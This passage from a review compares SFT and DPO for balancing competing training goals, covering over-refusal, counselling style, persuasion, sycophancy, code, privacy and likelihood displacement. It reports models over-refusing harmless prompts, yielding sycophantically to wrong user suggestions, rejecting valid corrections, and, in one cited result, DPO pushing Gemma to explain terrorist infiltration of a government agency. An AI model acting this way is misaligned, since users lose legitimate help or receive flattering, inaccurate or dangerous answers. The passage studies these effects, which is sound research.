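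SFT worked much better than DPO. Menezes and colleagues combined 1,539 refusals with helpful answers and general instructions. The resulting model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones. The data differed between the two methods, and two of the DPO attempts used an earlier version of the model, so the comparison is not matched. The result does agree with Cohere's experience that SFT adds safety more efficiently, and with the earlier point that preference training struggles when the desired response is rare.

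The balance still depended on the data mixture. The researchers kept the refusals and the helpful answers fixed and varied the share of general instructions from 10 to 60 per cent. Over-refusal fell from 32.4 per cent (11 of 34 harmless prompts) at the lowest share to 5.9 per cent (two prompts) when general instructions made up half of the data, then rose to 11.8 per cent (four prompts) at the highest share. The rise could easily be chance, but the earlier fall is more credible. Safety fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent between shares of 30 and 50 per cent, a change of two prompts out of 16.

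### What the studies agree on

The most consistent finding is that models should learn refusals through SFT first. DPO without a suitable SFT stage left the Aya model more harmful than SFT did, and it left the Portuguese model complying with harmful requests as before. Results are mixed on whether DPO after SFT makes models safer still. It did for three of the four models in the table from Neuwinger and colleagues, but it made the model slightly less safe in the main Aya experiment.

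Researchers also broadly agree that SFT on refusals can cause over-refusal and that the right harmless examples reduce it. Cohere's experience and the tests on matched prompts support preference training as a second remedy, though the OR-Bench results show that the benefit may not extend to other kinds of borderline request. None of these studies directly compares the two remedies by giving one model more SFT on well-matched harmless prompts and another DPO on the same prompts. It is therefore unclear how much of DPO's advantage comes from comparing responses and how much from extra training on the prompts that the SFT model got wrong.

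## Which method wins when the competing goals are not safety and helpfulness?

No method wins in every case. SFT was far better at teaching a fixed sentence pattern and usually better at improving code. DPO was better at matching a group's opinions without changing the model's style. In a study of counselling, adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than either SFT or DPO.

### A counsellor who neither argues nor gives in

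Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are considering a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues against the change, the counsellor should respect the client's right to decide but keep the subject open. Some counsellors fail by dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable, while others fail in the opposite way, by arguing or lecturing.

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested whether training a model against one of these failures pushes it towards the other. The study used 452 moments when a client resisted change, taken from transcripts of demonstration sessions, and kept 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. A language model scored possible responses from 0 to 3 on two goals. Persistence means keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss. Attunement means reflecting the client's view accurately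 and respecting their autonomy.

The researchers built preference pairs in which the chosen response did well on both goals, and varied how the rejected response failed. For SFT they used only the chosen responses. They also tested the untrained model with one more sentence in its prompt, an instruction to respect the client's autonomy without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. A judge from a different model family then made blind comparisons between each version's responses and the untrained model's, one goal at a time. The table shows the win rates for Qwen3-8B, with ties counted as half a win.

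| Version | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on good responses | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against giving in | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against both failures | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| Prompt alone | 45% | 81% |

Training the model with DPO to avoid confrontation made it more attuned but less persistent. In one test case, a client says they drink five or six beers over an evening, but not in a row. Before this training, the model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. Afterwards, it called the client's remark a good point and agreed that the total mattered less than how the client drank. Across the test set, the share of responses containing pushy phrases such as "you should" fell from 31 to 22 per cent.

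Using DPO to train against giving in changed little, probably because the model seldom gave in anyway. Of the responses sampled from the untrained Qwen3-8B, 35 per cent were confrontational and only 8.5 per cent gave in. This imbalance may also explain why training against both failures did not solve the problem. As the researchers raised the share of confrontation among the rejected responses from zero to 100 per cent, persistence fell steadily from 52 to 40 per cent and attunement rose from 53 to 61 per cent, so DPO improved one goal while worsening the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs a signal against both failures, but their own even mixture of the two still lowered persistence to 42 per cent.

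A smaller β moved the model further in the same direction. With β at 0.05, persistence fell to 26 per cent and attunement rose to 73 per cent, compared with 38 and 61 per cent in the matching run with β at 0.5.

SFT reduced persistence without a clear gain in attunement, which is surprising because the model was trained to imitate responses rated well on both goals. Before fine-tuning, the model may have been more persistent than the responses it learned to imitate. It averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence, while a response needed only a 2 to count as good. The researchers attribute DPO's loss of persistence to optimising against confrontation, but SFT lost at least as much without training on any rejected responses. It is uncertain which method preserved persistence better, because SFT had only one run and its 95 per cent interval for persistence, 28 to 43 per cent, overlaps the interval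 for DPO, 35 to 45 per cent.

The prompt raised attunement much more than DPO did, and its interval for persistence, 37 to 53 per cent, is consistent with no loss. The two goals therefore conflict less than the DPO results suggest. The prompt also had the advantage of naming both goals, which a model trained on preference pairs has to infer.

The loss of persistence under DPO was consistent across models. After training against confrontation, Qwen2.5-7B had win rates of 39 per cent for persistence and 51 per cent for attunement, and Llama-3.1-8B had 38 and 55 per cent. The win rate for persistence was below 50 per cent in all nine runs, three for each model. The results for training against giving in are much weaker for these two models, because the researchers could collect only 20 suitable pairs for one and 47 for the other.

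Chen and colleagues also report that DPO had no effect when the rejected responses were scripted, but worked once they added failures the model had produced itself. They had also tripled the number of passes through the data and doubled the learning rate since that early run, so the source of the responses may not fully explain the improvement.

It is hard to tell how much the loss of persistence matters, because people disagree about what persistence is. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, two judge models reached 0.73 for persistence, up from 0.45 before the researchers required them to quote the words that kept the subject under discussion. Agreement among three human coders with counselling training averaged 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. One coder gave high persistence scores to pushy responses, although the rating scale was meant to treat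 pushiness separately. When the coders compared pairs of responses directly, their majority agreed with the judge on 76 per cent of the decided cases for persistence and 71 per cent for attunement.

The researchers also scored real counsellors' responses. Attunement averaged 1.56 in sessions that experts considered good and 0.49 in poor ones, but persistence was slightly lower in the good sessions (1.66 versus 1.95). A small loss of persistence may therefore do little harm, and a concession that looks weak in a single response can be sensible in a longer conversation.

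### Resisting false arguments and accepting true ones

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, had more success in training a model against two opposite failures, giving in to false arguments and rejecting valid corrections. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions about safety and about professional subjects such as law and physics. It then faced three rounds of argument for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong.

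The researchers trained one version with DPO on pairs that favoured resisting false arguments. For another, they added pairs that favoured accepting corrections. They also tried prompting the model to accept correct information and be wary of the rest. In the table, "misled" is the share of right answers that the model abandoned, and "corrected" is the share of wrong answers that it changed to right ones.

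| Version | Safety: misled | Safety: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Knowledge: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Prompt alone | 81.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| DPO to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| DPO to resist, a fifth of the data | 13.6% | 64.8% | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| DPO to resist and accept | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

The model trained only to resist became too reluctant to change its answers. On safety questions it almost never did, whether the argument was true or false. Adding pairs that favoured accepting corrections kept the model mostly open to correction and still made it much harder to mislead. The prompt, which was very effective in the counselling study, left the model easy to mislead.

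On knowledge questions, the two-sided data had no such advantage. A model trained only to resist, using a fifth of the data, was misled slightly less often and corrected slightly more often than the model trained on both kinds of pair. Stopping one-sided training early can apparently produce a similar compromise.

The difference between the two subjects probably reflects how well the model can identify correct answers in each. It can treat true and false arguments differently only if it can tell them apart. After two-sided training, it answered 89 per cent of safety questions correctly before any persuasion, but only 38 per cent of knowledge questions. When the model can't identify the right answer, being harder to persuade also makes it reject corrections.

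The correction rates for safety are also based on few questions. The model trained on both kinds of pair initially got only about 52 of the 472 safety questions wrong, and each model received corrections on its own set of mistakes. Tan and colleagues did not test SFT, so their experiment gives evidence about which pairs to use, but not about whether demonstrations of both behaviours would have worked as well.

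### Can preference pairs express "both"?

The most lopsided comparison of the two methods is in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025), which concerns gender stereotypes in descriptions of people at work. The model had to complete a sentence beginning, for example, "The nurse was", using at least one of ten agentic words, such as "confident" or "ambitious", and at least one of ten communal words, such as "caring" or "loyal".

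For SFT, Mahesh generated 750 sentences by filling 18 templates with words from the lists. For DPO, Mahesh used 750 pairs in which a sentence with both kinds of word was preferred to one without both. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three runs each. After SFT, 99.87 per cent of the model's sentences contained both kinds of word, compared with about 4.5 per cent after DPO. Another 29 per cent of the sentences after DPO had only one kind, and 66 per cent had neither.

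Mahesh concludes that preference pairs can rank outputs but cannot encode a requirement for two things at once, and extends this conclusion to RLHF. The mathematics does not support that. A reward can be 1 when both kinds of word are present and 0 otherwise:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains both kinds of word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the reference model writes such sentences with probability $q$, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the trained model this probability of writing one:

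$$P^*(\text{both}) = \frac{q\, e^{1/\beta}}{q\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-q)}$$

Mahesh used a β of 0.1, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 22,000. If the reference model wrote one suitable sentence in a thousand, the optimal model would write them 96 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent if the reference model wrote only one in ten thousand. A model can learn the same rule from comparisons, provided that sentences with both kinds of word are preferred to all others.

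The experiment may not have met that condition. Mahesh's example of a rejected response has agentic words and no communal ones. If the pairs seldom include a sentence with neither kind of word, the loss does little to discourage such sentences.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with an example of three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair favours the first over the second. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. It has eliminated the rejected response, but it has also made the chosen one less likely and moved the probability from both to the third, which appears nowhere in the data. SFT on the first response has a loss of zero only if the model always gives that response.

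Their theorem shows more generally that when the SFT loss approaches zero, the model becomes certain to give the chosen response, but when the DPO loss approaches zero, the model is only guaranteed to stop giving the rejected one. DPO may still teach the model to give the chosen response in practice, since a model that always gave it would also have a DPO loss of zero. The SFT result assumes one chosen response per prompt. If there are several, SFT teaches the model to reproduce the mixture.

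In Mahesh's experiment, sentences with neither kind of word could be the third response. But DPO may not have made them more common. Three other models that Mahesh tested without any training wrote such sentences about 80 to 87 per cent of the time, so the rate of 66 per cent after DPO could mean that DPO made them less common, but not by nearly enough.

Several features of the experiment favoured SFT. Its demonstrations followed simple templates, and the test checked only for words from the two lists, so the model could pass by learning to fill in the templates. DPO started from a model that had not been through SFT and probably wrote very few suitable sentences. DPO's learning rate was also a quarter of SFT's, but it was still higher than the rates in the DPO experiments on counselling and persuasion, so a low rate is a less likely explanation. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can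 teach a simple pattern from 750 examples, but poor evidence about what preference pairs can express.

### Correct code that is also fast or simple

Yin and colleagues use their theorem to predict when each method will work better. If a best answer exists and a test can confirm it, as with code that has to produce the right output, SFT on such answers should be enough. If there might be a better answer than the chosen one, as with the speed of a program, DPO after SFT should help the model find it, because DPO can shift probability to responses outside the data.

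They tested this on six open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The training data came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, with about 3,100 to 9,100 pairs for each quality they wanted to improve. They measured efficiency by counting processor instructions and simplicity by counting the independent paths through a program. Code smells are signs of poor structure that may cause trouble later. The table averages the results over the six models. The security row shows the share of responses that were secure, and the other rows show the share of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts met the standard.

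| Standard | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Secure | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Correct, without code smells | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Correct and efficient | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Correct and simple | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

The results fit the first prediction well. For all six models, SFT alone was best or joint best on correctness and best on code smells. Adding DPO made almost no difference to security.

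The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Adding DPO to SFT increased the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution for four of the six models, but by no more than 0.4 percentage points, or two problems out of 500. For one of the other two, the share fell by 2.6 points. SFT alone did better on simplicity for five of the six.

DPO does better on a different measure. Among correct solutions, the share that were also efficient rose from an average of 83.6 per cent after SFT to 86.2 per cent after DPO. This measure excludes problems that the model can no longer solve. Yin and colleagues suggest that DPO may reduce the number of correct solutions, which would explain why the gain largely disappears when solutions must be both correct and efficient. They also report that adding DPO made code more concise.

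### Pairs in which one version is at least as good on both goals

Developers can try to avoid a trade-off by keeping only pairs on which the goals do not conflict. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) did this for a model that rewrites comments to hide the commenter's personal details, such as age, job and location, while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. The model turned "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" into "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which no longer suggests a software developer but is also vaguer.

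The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite invented comments up to three times. After each rewrite, GPT-4o tried to guess the author's details and scored how useful the text remained. The training data included only pairs in which one version was more private than the other and at least as useful. SFT trained the model to turn the worse version into the better one, and DPO then trained it to prefer the better of two rewrites of the same text.

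At first, adding DPO after SFT made almost no difference. With Llama-3-8B, an attacking model guessed 62.5 per cent of the personal details correctly from the original comments, 46.0 per cent after SFT and 46.4 per cent after DPO. Usefulness fell from 0.958 after SFT to 0.952 after DPO, on a scale where the original text scores 1.

The result changed when the researchers also used the attacker's confidence to rank versions that revealed the same number of details. With this ranking, DPO cut the share of correct guesses from 45.8 to 37.9 per cent, while usefulness fell from 0.952 to 0.931. On harder texts, where the clues lay in the overall story rather than in single words, correct guesses fell from 67.1 to 61.4 per cent and usefulness from 0.952 to 0.934.

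Kim and colleagues describe DPO as a consistent improvement on SFT, but their results support this only for the version with confidence scores. In all three comparisons without those scores, DPO was slightly worse than SFT on both privacy and usefulness for the harder texts.

Usefulness fell even though no pair favoured a less useful text. One likely reason is that every chosen version was more private than the rejected one but only had to match it on usefulness, so the pairs encouraged heavier rewriting more consistently than they encouraged preserving meaning. GPT-4o also scored usefulness in whole points from 1 to 10, which can hide small losses.

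The exchange still looks worthwhile on the researchers' own overall measure, which is the proportional gain in privacy minus the proportional loss of usefulness. SFT with confidence scores achieves about 0.22, and adding DPO raises this to about 0.32. Someone who needed to preserve exact meaning might prefer the SFT model.

### Changing opinions without changing style

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, studied the conflict between the change developers want and the other changes that come with it. They trained models to give the opinions most common in 13 American demographic groups, such as Democrats, women or people on low incomes, and checked whether this also changed how the models behaved on unrelated questions.

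The researchers started from survey answers and had a language model write chat replies arguing for each possible answer. In every preference pair, the chosen reply supported the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supported another. Each group had between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs. SFT trained on the chosen replies, and DPO trained on the same pairs without an SFT stage first. Four models and 13 groups gave 52 matched comparisons.

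DPO matched group opinions better than SFT did for 83 per cent of the groups. On about 265 new questions, the untrained models favoured a group's most common answer 40 per cent of the time on average, compared with 45 per cent after SFT and 47 per cent after DPO. With a prompt that only named the group, the figure was 41 per cent.

SFT also changed the models' style much more than DPO did. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and chose posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. SFT made the models hedge less in all 52 cases, by more than a point on a five-point scale, and affirm the poster less in 81 per cent of cases. DPO left hedging and affirmation close to their original levels.

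Zhao and colleagues do not count these changes as harm, since plainer answers might be an improvement. For other changes, the better direction is clear. They measured how much accuracy a model lost when the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. Three of the four models lost less after DPO than after SFT, including OLMo-3-7B, which lost 4.2 percentage points after DPO and 11.9 after SFT. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, losing 4.5 points after DPO and 3.6 after SFT.

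The change in style may come from how the researchers produced the replies. They asked for a firm position without hedging in both replies of each pair. SFT imitates the whole chosen reply, including its blunt manner. DPO trains on the contrast between the two replies, so the effects of their shared manner largely cancel and the difference in opinion remains. The researchers also suggest that DPO stays closer to the original model because it uses that model as a reference. SFT's learning rate was twice DPO's, which could have added to its side effects.

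DPO's advantage in matching opinions should be treated with some caution. The researchers judged which answer a model favoured by comparing the probabilities it gave to prewritten replies. DPO trains almost exactly this ability, so the test may overstate its advantage, and a model that ranks a group's opinion highest might not express that opinion in its own words. The researchers also trained each model only once per group.

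### The results side by side

The reasons in this table are the most plausible ones, since no experiment isolated a single cause.

| Competing goals | Training data | Best result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and respect for a client's autonomy | About 500 to 1,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B | Prompt alone | The prompt named both goals, while SFT and DPO against confrontation both reduced persistence |
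| Resisting false arguments and accepting corrections | About 48,000 training samples covering both | DPO on both kinds of pair for safety questions (SFT not tested) | The model usually knew which answer was safe |
| Two kinds of word in one sentence | 750 templated sentences or 750 pairs | SFT | The demonstrations showed the exact pattern, and DPO had no SFT stage first |
| Correct code that is also efficient or simple | About 3,400 pairs for each quality | SFT, by a small margin over SFT then DPO | DPO improved some solutions but may have made fewer of them correct |
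| Privacy and usefulness of a text | Pairs with one version more private and at least as useful | SFT then DPO, with confidence scores | Finer privacy rankings gave DPO more to learn from, at some cost in usefulness |
| A group's opinions and an unchanged style | 13,500 to 28,170 pairs per group | DPO | Both replies in a pair had the same style, so mainly the opinion changed |

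## Why does direct preference optimisation sometimes miss the balance its data ask for?

DPO can fail to produce a model that balances two goals well, even when the preference pairs favour a good balance. This has four common causes. Training may make the chosen responses less likely, the pairs may contain responses that the model would never write, a small majority among labellers may become near-unanimity in the model's output, and training against one failure may cause the opposite failure. Each problem has at least a partial remedy.

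### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' shifts. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt both start with a probability of 0.10, and that training changes these to 0.05 and 0.005. The gap is then

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \log 0.5 - \log 0.05 = \log 10 \approx 2.30$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.585, although the chosen response has become half as likely. If training had instead raised the chosen response to 0.50 and left the rejected one at 0.10, the loss would have been higher, at about 0.616.

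In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace this to the shape of the logarithm. A probability cannot exceed one, so raising the chosen response's probability can widen the gap only so far, but the logarithm of the rejected response's probability can fall without limit. In the example, the two responses together lose 0.145 of probability, which must go to responses outside the pair.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability during training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recorded it in GPT-2 Medium, a small model, over 1,000 passes through 100 preference pairs. The average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones.

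That is far more repetition than usual, but Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern after five or six passes. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, log probability fell by an average of 11.9 for chosen responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. DPO had therefore concentrated probability on what the model was already most likely to write. A fall of 11.9 makes a whole response about 150,000 times less likely, but if the response is 100 tokens long, each token becomes only about 11 per cent less likely on average.

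Displacement can directly undermine safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier result in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO could make it comply, because probability moved away from refusals. The paper also notes that earlier work links displacement to pairs of similar responses. If both are refusals, for instance, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

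Direct preference optimisation can make the chosen response either more or less likely. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The researchers suggest that the larger model could separate the responses better, and that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more because they come from models of different ability. Since the model and the data both changed, we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more.

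### Limiting the push against rejected responses

Cho and colleagues' remedy, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference model's probability, so suppressing the rejected response soon stops reducing the loss. In the example above, the mixture is 0.0525 and the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.696.

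Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, if the loss falls at every training step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, that probability could still fall by half. In a test on a small Qwen model, bounded DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses, while ordinary DPO lowered it.

The effect on the model's outputs was smaller. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, bounded DPO scored 27.2 against 25.3 for DPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

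Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push against a rejected response once its probability is low. In their Pythia experiment, chosen responses then gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated responses lost only 1.4. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5, so a better model can have a smaller gap. Cal-DPO, an existing method that pulls the rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well, with a gain of 1.0. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty itself, replacing the KL divergence with other measures.

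### Pairs that the model would never produce

The DPO loss falls by the same amount whether the probability of a rejected response drops from one in ten to one in 200 or from one in a billion to one in 20 billion. The first change frees a lot of probability for better responses, but the second frees almost none. That may be why scripted bad responses had no effect in the counselling study. Chen and colleagues report that the model learned to rank about 80 per cent of the training pairs correctly, but only by lowering the probability of responses it was already unlikely to produce.

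In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues separated two features that can help with this problem. On-policy sampling means training on fresh responses that the model generates. A negative gradient is any part of an update that lowers a response's probability. SFT on preferred responses has neither feature, DPO on fixed pairs has only the negative gradient, and standard reinforcement learning has both.

Some of their experiments used artificial goals based on length. When the goal was the shortest possible response, which the reference model seldom wrote, DPO did much better than using SFT to train on the preferred responses, and reinforcement learning improved when its samples were fresher. When the gowas the average length, which the model already tended to write, the methods performed about equally well.

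The two features also worked well together. A version of DPO that kept drawing new pairs from the model learned faster than ordinary DPO and reached a better result when the goal was far from the model's usual behaviour. A reward model trained on the original preference data labelled the new pairs, so the improvement required no extra human labels.

Later work puts more weight on the quality of the chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses. The table shows the model's win rates after training on UltraFeedback, measured on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation that adjusts for response length. Before DPO, its win rate was 12.7 per cent.

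| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response made a difference of less than three points, compared with more than ten for changing the chosen one. In another test with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

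SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8 per cent, almost as high as the best DPO result. DPO with the best and worst responses had a clearer lead on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, scoring 62.2 against 57.1 for SFT. Including rejected responses therefore helped, though only a little in general conversation.

Pan and colleagues also analysed a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains. For a small $\beta$, each update is approximately an SFT update plus a weak pull towards the reference model. Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear loss. In practice, the DPO version had a win rate of 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for SFT.

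On-policy data helped most when the chosen responses were high-quality. When the model's own rejected responses made up 10 per cent of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further improvement.

Both studies imply that the pairs have to include good responses. If the model sometimes writes these, sampling from it can supply them. Otherwise, they have to come from people or a stronger model. The studies can also both be right about rejected responses, because it may matter that training makes a rejected response less likely, even if it doesn't matter much how bad that response is.

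Their results for SFT are harder to reconcile. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO improved a model much more than SFT did when SFT used the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, but Pan and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on general conversation. Pan and colleagues trained on the best of several responses, which may have left less for comparisons to add. The two studies also used different models and measures.

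To teach a model to balance two goals, a sensible pair would contrast a careful answer with a failure the model actually produces. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the best source of pairs may change during training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model is too limited to represent the ideal solution, changing how often each pair appears can reverse the result of DPO. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the model can end up with a lower average reward than it started with.

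### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose that 60 per cent of labellers prefer a direct answer and 40 per cent prefer one with careful caveats, an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). If every pair compares these two answers, SFT on the chosen responses gives the direct answer 60 per cent of the time. DPO gives it far more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share $p$ of the labels corresponds to a reward gap of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum divides this gap by $\beta$ before turning it back into odds:

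$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{direct})}{\pi^*(\text{caveats})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{direct})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{caveats})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the direct answer grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the direct one 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how much other majorities grow from the same starting point.

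| Labels for the direct answer | Output after SFT | Output after DPO, β = 0.1 | Output after DPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses this two-response case and notes that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the extreme case, with no penalty, as preference collapse.

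The power of $1/\beta$ does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Pan and colleagues derive it for any number of responses by assuming that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the labellers disagree. If one answer is better and 40 per cent of the labels are mistakes, the model should give that answer nearly every time. If the labellers want different things, amplification means the model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. Pooled labels don't show which case applies.

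Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tested this with survey questions on global issues. They built preference pairs in which the chosen replies expressed each opinion as often as people in a given country held it. During DPO, the model increasingly favoured the chosen replies over the rejected ones for majority opinions. For the least common opinions, it favoured the rejected replies, and did so more strongly as training continued.

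They then measured how far the model's opinions were from the country's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For American opinions and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the distance was 0.122 after SFT and 0.352 after DPO. The results for Pakistan and South Africa were similar.

Their remedy, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model state an opinion $b$ and then write a reply that supports it:

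$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid b, x)$$

One part of GDPO's loss trains the model to state each opinion as often as the group holds it. The other applies DPO to the reply that follows, training the model to favour replies that fit the stated opinion over those that do not. Preferences from people with opposite views then no longer push the same probability both up and down. GDPO reduced the distance for American opinions to 0.068, and GPT-4o judged that 58 per cent of replies matched the stated opinion, compared with 47 per cent after either SFT or DPO.

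The first part of the loss, used alone, brought the model's distribution of opinions much closer to the group's, while the DPO part alone did not. GDPO therefore corrects the amplification mainly by going back to a form of imitation when the model chooses an opinion. It also requires the opinion behind each preference, which many datasets do not include. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country.

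GDPO suits questions on which a range of answers is appropriate, but, like SFT on mixed demonstrations, it would not produce a compromise.

### When training against one failure leads to another

Suppose developers worry only about unsafe answers, so the preferred answer in every pair about bleach is the careful one, not the bare one. The two models below have the same DPO loss because both make the careful answer 16 times as likely as the bare one.

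| Model | Bare answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Mostly refuses | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The preference pairs contain no information about refusals, so the model's existing tendencies and the similarities between responses determine where the lost probability goes. SFT on the careful answer would favour the first model, because the SFT loss depends on that answer's actual probability.

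A rejected response can also have qualities worth keeping. Confrontational counsellors stay on the subject, so training against confrontation can also weaken persistence, as it did in the counselling study.

That loss of persistence was greater at a low $\beta$, and the strength of each update helps explain why. For a pair with gap $g$, it is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$$

At the start of training, when $g = 0$, this is 0.25 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.025 for $\beta = 0.05$. When the gap reaches 10, it has fallen to about 0.003 for $\beta = 0.5$ but only to 0.019 for $\beta = 0.05$. With a small $\beta$, training therefore keeps pushing down the probability of the rejected response long after the model has learned to prefer the chosen one.

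Raising $\beta$ reduces this but can also weaken the intended effect of training. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from overusing certain phrases. The model's writing deteriorated substantially once it ranked more than about 40 per cent of the pairs correctly. A $\beta$ of 1.0 lessened the damage but weakened the suppression of the phrases by 15.9 per cent. With the paper's own method, which switches off the training signal once the chosen option leads by a set margin, the model ranked nearly 100 per cent of the pairs correctly with little damage to its writing.

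A more direct remedy is to include pairs that train the model against both failures. If the careful answer also beats the refusal in some pairs, the two models in the table no longer have the same loss. This remedy worked for safety questions in Tan and colleagues' persuasion experiment, but not in the counselling study, where the model seldom gave in to begin with.

### What the rejected response contributes

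Despite these problems, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the push against rejected responses can also help, so developers may not want to weaken it throughout training. The researchers divided each DPO update into a positive part, which makes the chosen response more likely, and a negative part, which makes the rejected one less likely. They then collected the final model's answers to new prompts and measured whether, at earlier stages of training, each part moved the model towards those answers or away from them.

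On prompts similar to the training data, the positive part produced most of the change in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative part held it back. Later, the two parts swapped roles. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar swap.

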